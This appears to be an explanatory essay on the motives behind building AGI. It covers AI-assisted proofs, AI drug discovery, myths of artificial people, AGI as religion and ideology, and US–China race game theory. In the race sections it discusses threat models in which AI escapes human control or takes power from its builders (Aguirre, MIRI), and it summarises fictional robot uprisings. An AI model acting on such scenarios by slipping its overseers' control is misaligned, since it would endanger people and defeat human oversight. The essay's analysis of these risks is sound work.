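Then in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof. Skilled forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026.

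Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step. The proof was 17 million lines long, and mathematicians confirmed it within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. People also compared the statement the code proved with a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, to make sure it was the right one. One of the checking programs took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

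These results strongly support the premise that intelligence is the main limit, at least in mathematics. People had all the materials they needed for a proof and still hadn't found one. The statistician Nate Silver, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reasonably asked what mathematicians would have achieved with the same money and strong incentives, but a $1 million prize for Navier–Stokes had been on offer since 2000. A 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI, is a better reason for doubt. Williams says mathematicians are still working through it. If it holds up, AI brought the proof forward by months rather than decades.

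The cost of the AI's work depended on the problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the computing cost for Navier–Stokes at millions of dollars. OpenAI said the ten August results cost roughly $2,000, apparently in total, though Willison read that as the cost of each. Mowshowitz notes that the figure leaves out failed attempts and the cost of developing the model.

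The October release allows a fuller cost estimate. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly prices that at $100 to $1,000. It also reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and counted 63 percent of the 372 results, or about 234, as full solutions. If a failure cost as much as a success, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, which is at most a month or two of a professor's salary. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others, so the time people spend checking proofs adds something to the cost.

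Checking proofs has become faster too. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 working hours to translate the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper into Lean, while AI took 17 hours. He says the cost fell by a factor of about ten thousand. But he compares people's total working hours with the hours that passed while the AI worked, and OpenAI could have run many copies of its model at once, so the saving in money may be quite different.

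The mathematical results so far provide little evidence about whether discoveries reach people. One October paper took a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, but Leech and colleagues rate its practical value as "none". The result would let some computer programs work without random guesses, though the versions that use them are already fast.

The results also do not settle Hassabis's main doubt about AI in science. He said in the interview with Manyika that asking the right question is the hardest part, and that AI could not yet come up with a conjecture as good as Riemann's. He suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In 2026 AI answered questions that people had chosen, some more than a century old. Williams adds that the ability to answer them may not carry over to messier work, such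 as planning a wedding.

### From proteins to patients

Hassabis looks for problems with a huge number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulation to learn from, and a clear measure of success. Only some problems in biology meet these criteria, but finding mathematical proofs suits them well because a checker can show within minutes or hours whether the AI has succeeded.

Protein structure was one of those places. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and an average one could in principle fold in about 10³⁰⁰ ways. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shape within seconds, and over a year it did so for all 200 million proteins known to science. But it learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out with expensive equipment over three or four decades, and Hassabis says this was "just about enough". AlphaFold supports the premise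 that machines can supply intelligence cheaply, but it also shows how much that can depend on slow laboratory work by people.

He would also like to simulate a whole cell, perhaps starting with yeast. Researchers could then explore ideas on a computer and use the laboratory only to confirm the best ones. If that worked, biology would become more like mathematics, and computing would replace much of the waiting in the drug example.

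For now, drugs still have to go through trials, which can take much longer than designing them, as in the bottleneck example. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein that seems to drive idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. This took about 18 months and produced a candidate drug, rentosertib, by early 2021. More than four years later, Xu and colleagues published the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients in Nature Medicine. On average, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These results are encouraging, but the groups were very small, and the drug still needed larger trials.

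In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues tallied the trial results of drugs discovered with AI. Of the 24 drugs that had completed the first stage, which mainly tests safety, 21 had passed. That is about 88 percent, compared with a usual rate of 40 to 65 percent. Only 4 of 10 had passed the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, about the usual rate. Ten drugs are too few to be sure of much, but the pattern makes sense if AI is already good at designing safe molecules and no better than people at predicting which ones will help patients.

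Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib fits this pattern. Its designers combined machine learning with simulations of how molecules bind, and Takeda reported in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two large final-stage trials. But doctors were already treating psoriasis with another drug that blocks the same protein, so the designers used the software to improve the molecule and didn't have to discover anything new about the disease. Recursion, another company that relies on AI, tested REC-994 for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Early scans looked promising, but the company dropped the drug in 2025 because the improvement did not last, which a shorter trial would not have shown.

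When a suitable drug already exists, the main obstacle to treating a disease can be working out which drug it is. In February 2020, researchers at the company BenevolentAI used AI to search existing knowledge about drugs and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill, for Covid. American regulators allowed doctors to use it that November. A British trial with over 8,000 hospital patients later found that 12 percent of those who took it died within four weeks, compared with 14 percent of those who didn't. Doctors already knew a good deal about the pill's safety, so using it saved years compared with developing a new drug.

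The best evidence of a direct benefit to patients comes from a much narrower system. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI software scored each breast scan in one group for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 percent.

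Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which tend to be dangerous. There were 12 percent fewer of these with AI, but chance could explain the difference. The trial supports the premises about cheap intelligence and benefits reaching people, but it offers no direct support for building a general mind, because the software only reads mammograms. The software reads a scan very quickly, but the trial took almost five years from the first scans to the final results.

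### Who gets the cure

Amodei is more confident that AI will make discoveries than that they will reach everyone. Average income is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if only rich countries benefited. He hopes about half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His main precedent is smallpox, which vaccination campaigns wiped out in the 1970s. He also expects AI to invent treatments that are easier to deliver, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine.

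Measles is a less hopeful precedent. A cheap and very effective vaccine has existed since 1963, but the disease still kills roughly 100,000 people a year, most of them small children. More intelligence might help health workers plan their routes or persuade worried parents, but someone still has to pay for the clinics, keep the vaccine cold and get it through war zones. Amodei recognises that corruption, weak institutions and distrust of medicine stand in the way, and says that AI companies and the governments of rich countries will have to make an effort to help.

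## Myths, religion and the wish to create artificial people

Amodei bases his hope that people might live to 150 on recent biology, but people dreamed of escaping death through artificial bodies long before they had the biology or the machines. They also dreamed of servants that never tire. Poets described artificial people nearly three thousand years ago, so the desire that brings customers to today's AI companies existed long before those companies did.

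### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal study stories about AI at the University of Cambridge. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted the hopes they found into four kinds, each with a matching fear:

- Immortality and inhumanity: machines could help people live far longer, but someone who swaps enough of a body for machinery may lose the self that was worth preserving.
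- Ease and obsolescence: machines could do all the work, and then nobody would need the workers.
- Gratification and alienation: machines could satisfy every desire so well that people lose interest in each other.
- Dominance and uprising: machines could give their owners power over others, then turn it on the owners.

Two scholars drew the pairs from their reading of mostly English-language Western works, and another reader might have sorted the stories differently. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, objects that grouping stories so broadly leaves out the history behind each one, and that novels and factual writing are different kinds of evidence.

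In their history *The automaton chronicles*, Cave and Dihal (2018) explain why hopes for artificial servants and soldiers are unstable. People want beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". The perfect servant or soldier needs intellect and the ability to act independently, but these qualities also enable it to refuse orders.

Cave and Dihal say that control makes the difference between hope and fear. This explains the fear of an uprising better than it explains the other fears. A machine that can do all your work can also replace you, even if your employer has full control of it. An artificial friend can come between you and your family by doing exactly what you ask. In both cases, fulfilling the hope is enough to bring about the fear.

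For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed a representative sample of 1,078 British adults. They asked those who had heard of AI to rate each of the eight ideas from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), without labelling any of them as a hope or a fear. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned and scores of 8 to 10 as excited.

| Hope | Excited | Concerned | Paired fear | Excited | Concerned |
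|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 25% | 21% | Inhumanity | 8% | 38% |
| Ease | 29% | 13% | Obsolescence | 8% | 51% |
| Gratification | 11% | 30% | Alienation | 8% | 51% |
| Dominance | 17% | 34% | Uprising | 7% | 45% |

Two of the four supposed hopes worried more people than they excited. One was gratification, which the survey described as a perfect friend who is always there to listen. Although that sounds wholly pleasant, almost three times as many people were concerned as excited. Cave and colleagues think respondents saw the fear behind the hope. That is plausible, but people may just have found the idea of a computer friend silly or sad. Data on whether the people who wanted ease also feared obsolescence would be stronger evidence. The researchers also acknowledge that they mistakenly mentioned relationships in the description of obsolescence, which made it overlap with alienation.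 They ran the survey before ChatGPT existed, when hardly anyone had tried such a friend.

### Four artificial people

In the Iliad, the lame blacksmith god Hephaestus has golden handmaidens with understanding, speech and strength, who hold him up as he walks. They fit the hope of gratification because they seem to know what he needs, and Homer mentions no drawback. The matching fear appears much later, in E. T. A. Hoffmann's 1816 story "The Sandman". A student, Nathanael, falls in love with Olimpia, not realising that she is an automaton. She says little except "Ah, ah!", but he thinks her a far better listener than his fiancée, whom he has called a lifeless automaton for criticising his poetry.

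The golem of Jewish legend is a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life with sacred words. In the best-known version, which spread in the nineteenth century, Rabbi Judah Loew makes one in sixteenth-century Prague to protect the Jews from attack. In several tellings it runs wild and he has to turn it back into clay. The story fits the themes of dominance and uprising, although "dominance" is an odd word for a persecuted minority's wish for protection. It also weakens the claim that danger comes from giving a machine a mind of its own. The golem usually can't speak and has little will. It is dangerous because it is strong, takes orders literally and is hard to stop, all of which could be true of a mindless machine. When Israel's Weizmann Institute built a new computer in the 1960s, Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, suggested calling it Golem Aleph, or Golem Number One.

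Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) begins with the hope of conquering death. As a boy, Victor Frankenstein dreams of banishing disease. His mother dies of scarlet fever shortly before he leaves for university, where he begins to hope that he might one day revive the dead. Cave and Dihal pair the hope of conquering death with the fear of inhumanity, that people will give up too much of themselves in order to go on living. This fits Victor only loosely, because he gives up his health and family for his work but doesn't prolong his own life. His creature starts out gentle and kills only after its maker and everyone else has rejected it. Cave and Dihal also tell a probably invented story about René Descartes that fits the pairing better. His daughter Francine had died of scarlet fever at five, and he supposedly took a clockwork copy of her on a voyage to Sweden. When the sailors opened its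 box and it sat up, they threw it overboard.

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. In the play, a factory makes robots from artificial flesh and sells them for $150 each. One robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs three quarters of a cent an hour to run. When the builder Alquist says that every worker in the world will be unemployed, the factory's director, Domin, agrees, but says that within ten years goods will be almost free and people will live only to perfect themselves. Alquist answers that there was "some kind of virtue in toil and weariness".

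The robots later kill nearly everyone. One of the scientists, Dr Gall, has been giving them the ability to feel pain because they keep breaking their fingers in the machinery. He has also secretly made some of them more like people because the visitor Helena feels sorry for them. The others blame him for the revolt, but the business manager points out that he altered only a few hundred. The manager blames the number of robots, and says the company made so many to meet demand.

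Some engineers may have taken such stories as predictions. Heffernan notes that when Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control, he cited Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters destroy their machines for fear that the machines will evolve and take over. Butler had said that he was making fun of a bad analogy with Darwin's theory. Heffernan concludes that the fear of superintelligence comes from fiction, and that it distracts the people who hold it from the environmental damage their industry does. But the citation doesn't show that Turing relied only on fiction. He also reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, an argument that can be assessed without relying on fiction.

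### Making a mind for its own sake

The two founders of Capek's factory had different motives. Young Rossum wanted cheap labour. His uncle, Old Rossum, wanted to make a human being to prove that God was unnecessary, and had no interest in selling anything. Many people who built real machines seem to have done so largely to make something lifelike. In 1739 Jacques de Vaucanson showed Paris a mechanical duck that flapped its wings, ate and appeared to defecate by releasing pellets from a hidden compartment. It did no useful work, though Vaucanson charged people to see it.

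In 2015 the New Yorker reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's language models, had said he expected governments to misuse AI. When someone asked why he continued his research, he replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This is better evidence of motive than a mission statement, because a researcher who only wanted to look good would be unlikely to say it. It suggests that he enjoyed solving a problem, which may be quite different from wanting to create a person.

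People who want to build human-like minds often compare it with having children. Turing proposed in 1950 to build a "child machine" and educate it, mainly because a child's mind looked easier to program than an adult's. He also answered the objection that only God can create souls, saying that building a thinking machine would usurp God's power no more than having a child does. The roboticist Hans Moravec called his 1988 book *Mind Children* to express his view that intelligent machines should inherit the future.

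One argument compares making a machine with a mind to having a child. Parents don't have to show that a baby will be useful, because most of us think bringing up a new person can be worthwhile in itself. If a machine could have a mind, making one might be worthwhile in the same way.

Building AGI differs from having a child because parents expect a child to grow up and stop obeying them, while a company that sells a mind by the hour needs it to go on obeying. The motive then changes from old Rossum's wish to create people to young Rossum's wish to manufacture workers. Parents also take on duties. Victor Frankenstein hoped that a new species would bless him as its creator, and his worst fault was abandoning its first member. Nobody knows whether such neglect could harm a machine, but a builder who compares the work to parenthood can't reasonably ignore the question. AGI would also affect billions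 of people who had no say in the decision to build it, whereas a baby mostly changes the life of one family.

Some people connect artificial people with loss. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) compared 250 stories by people with 80 by language models, all written from the same prompts about someone who creates an artificial human and falls in love with it. Only the human writers wrote about loneliness and an obsession with creating life, and in 11 of their stories the artificial human replaced someone who had died. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has worked at Google since 2012, has said for years that he wants to use AI to bring back a likeness of his father, whose letters and papers he keeps in storage.

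### AGI as a religion

Some scholars see a religious pattern in the pursuit of AGI. The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineers had inherited a medieval Christian belief that the practical arts could restore the perfection Adam lost in Eden. He traced this belief from monasteries to the people working on nuclear weapons, spaceflight and AI.

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, argues that Moravec's and Kurzweil's popular books borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises this view.

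| Apocalyptic writings | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| A sharp divide between a corrupt world and a heavenly one | A sharp divide between body and mind, or biology and machine |
| Believers feel out of place in the world as it is | Brains learn slowly and bodies die |
| Christ rules on Earth for a thousand years before the final new world | Technology creates a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life |
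| The saved receive new, immortal bodies | People copy their minds into machines |

Some behaviour inside the companies also looks religious. Hanna and Bender (2025) mention in *The Myth of AGI* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" He also burned a wooden effigy that represented a badly behaved AI, a ritual that Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* calls odd. But football crowds chant too, and behaviour at a company retreat may be weak evidence of religious belief.

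A simpler explanation of the resemblance is that people everywhere dislike dying and working, so they imagine similar ways to avoid both. Chinese emperors who knew nothing of the Book of Revelation took elixirs of immortality. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has named AGI as its goal, and a medieval idea about Adam seems an unlikely reason. Noble's theory may fit some Western engineers, but it can't be the general explanation. Turing was 17 when his close friend Christopher Morcom died, and he afterwards wrote to Morcom's mother that the spirit might find a new body. His biographer Andrew Hodges connects this grief with Turing's interest in how a mind can exist in matter. But by 1950 Turing was not a believer, and he argued in terms of computation.

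The belief in AGI could be true even if Noble and Geraci are right about where it came from. Johannes Kepler looked for geometric order in the planets because he thought God had put it there, and his laws of planetary motion still hold. Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and people will be able to check that prediction whatever his reasons for making it. The origin of a belief matters more when we are taking someone's word for it. If an engineer would have expected machine salvation whatever the evidence, the engineer's confidence gives us little reason to share it, and we should look at the results instead.

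### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who once supported one of the movements they now attack, offered a more political explanation in 2024. They grouped seven movements under the name TESCREAL:

- transhumanism, the project of using technology to exceed human limits
- Extropianism, an especially optimistic transhumanist movement of the 1990s
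- singularitarianism, which expects AI to set off runaway progress
- cosmism, which wants minds to spread through the universe
- Rationalism, an online community devoted to clearer thinking
- effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with the money and time available
- longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future

Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies share members, donors and origins in twentieth-century eugenics, and that their followers see AGI as a route to utopia. They also make a practical objection, separate from this history, that engineers test a product against what it is supposed to do, and nobody can write that down for a system that is supposed to do everything.

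Public Seminar (2026) traces longtermism to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who as a graduate student found like-minded people on the Extropians' email list. Heffernan puts the membership of the Extropians' institute at only about 300 in 1994. Bostrom later founded an institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival, with funding from Elon Musk, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and others. Money from these circles also reached the AI companies. Hassabis and Legg met the investor Peter Thiel through a 2010 conference on the singularity, and his fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds a lot of research on the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Commercial investors showed little interest in AGI in 2010, so these movements probably helped start the industry.

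It is harder to say that the ideologies Gebru and Torres group together explain why people build AGI, because their adherents disagree about whether anyone should. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of Rationalism, wants governments to stop AGI development. Belsunces Gonçalves, who is as critical of longtermism as Gebru and Torres are, notes that Ben Goertzel opposes regulating AGI while Bostrom and Yudkowsky favour central control. Holding one of these ideologies is therefore a poor guide to whether someone would build AGI or try to ban it. Gebru and Torres could answer that both camps treat AGI as the most important thing in the world, and that this alone draws talent and money towards it. I think this is partly right, but it explains attention to AGI better than any particular decision to build it.

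The link to eugenics has the same limits as the link to religion. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. But Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation to statistics, and Gebru's own field uses it every day. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that talk of a TESCREAL bundle resembles a conspiracy theory and leaves out left-wing transhumanists. Hughes is a left-wing transhumanist himself, so he had a reputation to defend, but the group does exist. The history is a good reason to ask whom a promised utopia would include, but we can't infer from it what people who hold these views now would say.

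### AGI as a myth that attracts money

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, focus more on what the promise of AGI allows people to do than on whether people sincerely believe in it. They call AGI a vague term for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. While everyone waits for it, executives collect investment and public money, and politicians can put off difficult problems. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has said that we needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and Hanna and Bender say such promises helped motivate the measure. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1, so the promises swayed politicians less than Hanna and Bender feared.

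Belsunces Gonçalves thinks the vagueness of AGI keeps investors interested. He contrasts it with insulin, which people could soon judge by whether patients got better. Promoters of AGI can say it is close enough to need money now but too far away for anyone to demand results yet. He calls the imagined product a "sociotechnical fiction", meaning a story that people accept because scientists and engineers tell it. His main example is the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in April 2025, then the largest funding round for a private technology start-up.

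Belsunces Gonçalves's own list of forecasts only partly fits his theory. In 2011 Legg gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, and he gave the same forecast in 2023. A forecaster who wanted to avoid being proved wrong would have moved the date. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. That year is nearly over and, as Belsunces Gonçalves would expect, people can still argue about whether Amodei was right because they disagree about what would count as powerful AI.

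The most serious problem for both accounts is that the technology has kept improving. Hanna and Bender listed autonomous science among the inflated promises, arguing that a chatbot is good at one thing, predicting words. Since then, language models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Hanna and Bender's doubts that AI will solve homelessness seem much easier to defend, because a lack of intelligence isn't usually what causes a housing shortage.

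Hype and real progress can also go together. In the 1840s British investors lost fortunes on railway shares after wildly optimistic promises, but the boom left the country with much of its railway network. If a promise attracts money, we have a reason to check it carefully, but it may still come true.

### Does Japan welcome robots more than the West?

If religion and stories shape what people want from machines, people from different traditions should want different things. Writers often cite Japan as an example, saying that the Japanese love robots because Shinto holds that objects can have spirits, and because children there grew up with the heroic robot Astro Boy instead of Frankenstein's monster.

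Researchers who tested whether the Japanese are unusually fond of robots found less affection than they expected. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues reported on 467 people from seven countries who answered a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the most positive and the Mexicans the least, and the Japanese were not especially positive. About half of the sample came from online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so it was far from typical.

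Two years later, Karl MacDorman and his colleagues compared staff at an American and a Japanese university. They asked for opinions and also measured how quickly people paired words and pictures, which can reveal associations that people don't report. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups more readily linked pleasant words with humans and weapons with robots.

Surveys about AI, as opposed to robots, do find a difference. Cave and colleagues cite evidence that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about having AI as a friend. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with fewer than a third of people in Japan and 16 percent in South Korea. Shinto can't explain the South Korean figure. The West is also less gloomy about AI than this contrast suggests. *Exciting,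 Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites an analysis that found New York Times coverage of AI consistently more optimistic than pessimistic.

Japan's reputation for embracing robots also owes much to its government and manufacturers. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has described how officials promoted robots as a way to care for an ageing population without admitting many immigrants. In 2023, Japan had 419 industrial robots for every 10,000 factory workers, fewer than Germany (429) and South Korea (1,012), according to the International Federation of Robotics.

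## Power, rivalry and the claim that someone else will build it

Where Japanese officials promoted robots as carers, American officials more often describe advanced AI as a race against China. Talk of a race usually mixes three arguments:

- Power: whoever owns AGI will be able to dominate everyone else.
- Rivalry: if we don't build AGI, a rival will build it first and use it against us.
- Inevitability: somebody will build AGI whatever we do, so careful people should get there first.

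People can accept one of these and reject the others. A dictator might want AGI for power even if he has no rival. A researcher might join an AI company because she thinks AGI is unavoidable and dangerous, without wanting power for anyone.

### Decisive advantage

In 2014 Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for "complete world domination". As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain in *Against racing to AGI*, people expect AGI to provide one because a state with AGI could automate most labour, including research and planning, and turn the resulting economic and technological lead into a military one. Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that the military gain would have to come suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one or attack before it was complete. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since nobody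 can dominate a country that can still destroy cities in retaliation.

The atomic bomb, the usual comparison, did not bring domination. During the four years when only the United States had it, the Soviet Union took control of Eastern Europe and built its own bomb, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. A more ruthless American government might have gained more from the monopoly.

AI companies may find secrets just as hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which the companies reach level 2 or 3, but only level 5 would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. A country that is falling behind could steal a rival's model or sabotage the data centres used to train it.

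The American lead is also short. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, put it at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). That would be enough only if progress became much faster. If AI made AI research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen, but point out that developers would be most likely to lose control of systems improving at that speed, in which case no country would have the advantage.

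Katzke and Futerman note that the few people in charge of such a system would also have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup easier. OpenAI's founders worried about this in private. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk in an email that OpenAI's goal included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, and Sutskever objected to a company structure that would let Musk do the same. The email is good evidence that the founders took the power argument seriously. It is clearer evidence that they feared other people's power than that they wanted their own, though the two motives are hard to separate when the remedy is to build AGI yourself. Aguirre thinks companies and countries mostly want power from superintelligence, and that each expects to be its best guardian.

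### The call for a new Manhattan Project

The best-known official version of the rivalry argument is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. The commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. It also recommended long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for the project's supplies, which would require manufacturers to fill the project's orders before nearly all others.

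All 12 commissioners approved the report, but they can only advise. Aguirre observes that they gave surprisingly little justification for their leading proposal. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces.

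The original Manhattan Project shows that a race can continue after the reason for it has gone. Physicists urged the American government to build a bomb because they feared a German one. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed and kept working.

American governments have continued to talk about winning. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. In September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies backed a coordinated slowdown, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). Such statements rarely explain what the winner would gain. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American policy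 of staying ahead in technology generally, which doesn't require anyone to build AGI.

It is even less clear that China is racing to AGI. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to "general artificial intelligence" and for preventing its risks, but the phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy but none for reaching AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor its visible investment supported the idea of an AGI race. Some Chinese companies do aim to build AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment.

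Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", but the leaders signed nothing binding, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

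The mistrust is mutual. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to hold China back. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the experts did not speak for Beijing. American hawks are similarly suspicious of Chinese proposals.

### The race as a game

Suppose your country and a rival each choose whether to race to AGI or hold back. The table shows how good each outcome is for your country. The first two rows use numbers from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

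| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if a lone winner is safe | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if the danger falls on the winner too | 2 | 1 |

If the winner is safe, a country whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is best whatever the rival does, and since the rival reasons the same way, both countries race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a country certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing.

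Aguirre's main objection to the case for racing is that it assumes a state can control the AGI it builds. He argues that nobody knows how to make a very capable system either fully obedient or reliably well-meaning. He compares a person controlling superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's rules required it to obey the fern, the fern could not understand the business well enough to give an order. On this view, AGI takes power from its builder, and a country that races alone endangers itself as well as its rival.

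In the last row of the table, that danger lowers the lone racer's payoff to 2. If your rival holds back, you now get 3 by holding back as well and only 2 by racing, but racing is still the better choice if your rival races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

The numbers also show how much trust they need. If *p* is the chance that your rival holds back, you should hold back when

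3*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/2

If mutual restraint were worth 10, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, and the other payoffs stayed the same, a one-in-nine chance that the rival would hold back would be enough to justify restraint. But if the lone racer's payoff fell only from 4 to 3, as it does at one stage of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, the slightest doubt that the rival would hold back would be a reason to race.

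The choice between racing and restraint therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad a government thinks it would be. Suppose a catastrophe counts as 0, the same as losing to the rival. Racing alone then falls below 3 only if the chance of catastrophe is above 25 percent. Roussel and colleagues, who include Aguirre, put the risk from racing at 15 percent. A lone racer can then expect 0.85 × 4 = 3.4, so racing is still the better choice. At that risk, restraint is better only if the government counts catastrophe as much worse than defeat, at about −2.7 or lower on this scale.

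People disagree widely about these inputs. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. Trump said that critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". Anyone who accepts MIRI's conclusion has no reason to race, but the prisoner's dilemma remains for those who agree with Trump.

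Governments may also treat defeat and extinction as equally bad. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China builds it if they don't. Leaders who fear both outcomes equally will build it. The physicist Arthur Compton thought extinction was worse than defeat. During the Manhattan Project, when some of his colleagues wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

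### If one side cheats

The usual reply to Aguirre is that restraint fails if one side cheats, since a country that stops while its rival secretly continues gets the 0. The Soviet Union cheated in this way after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections. It secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles worked better. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and for 13 years inspectors from each country kept watch at a missile factory in the other.

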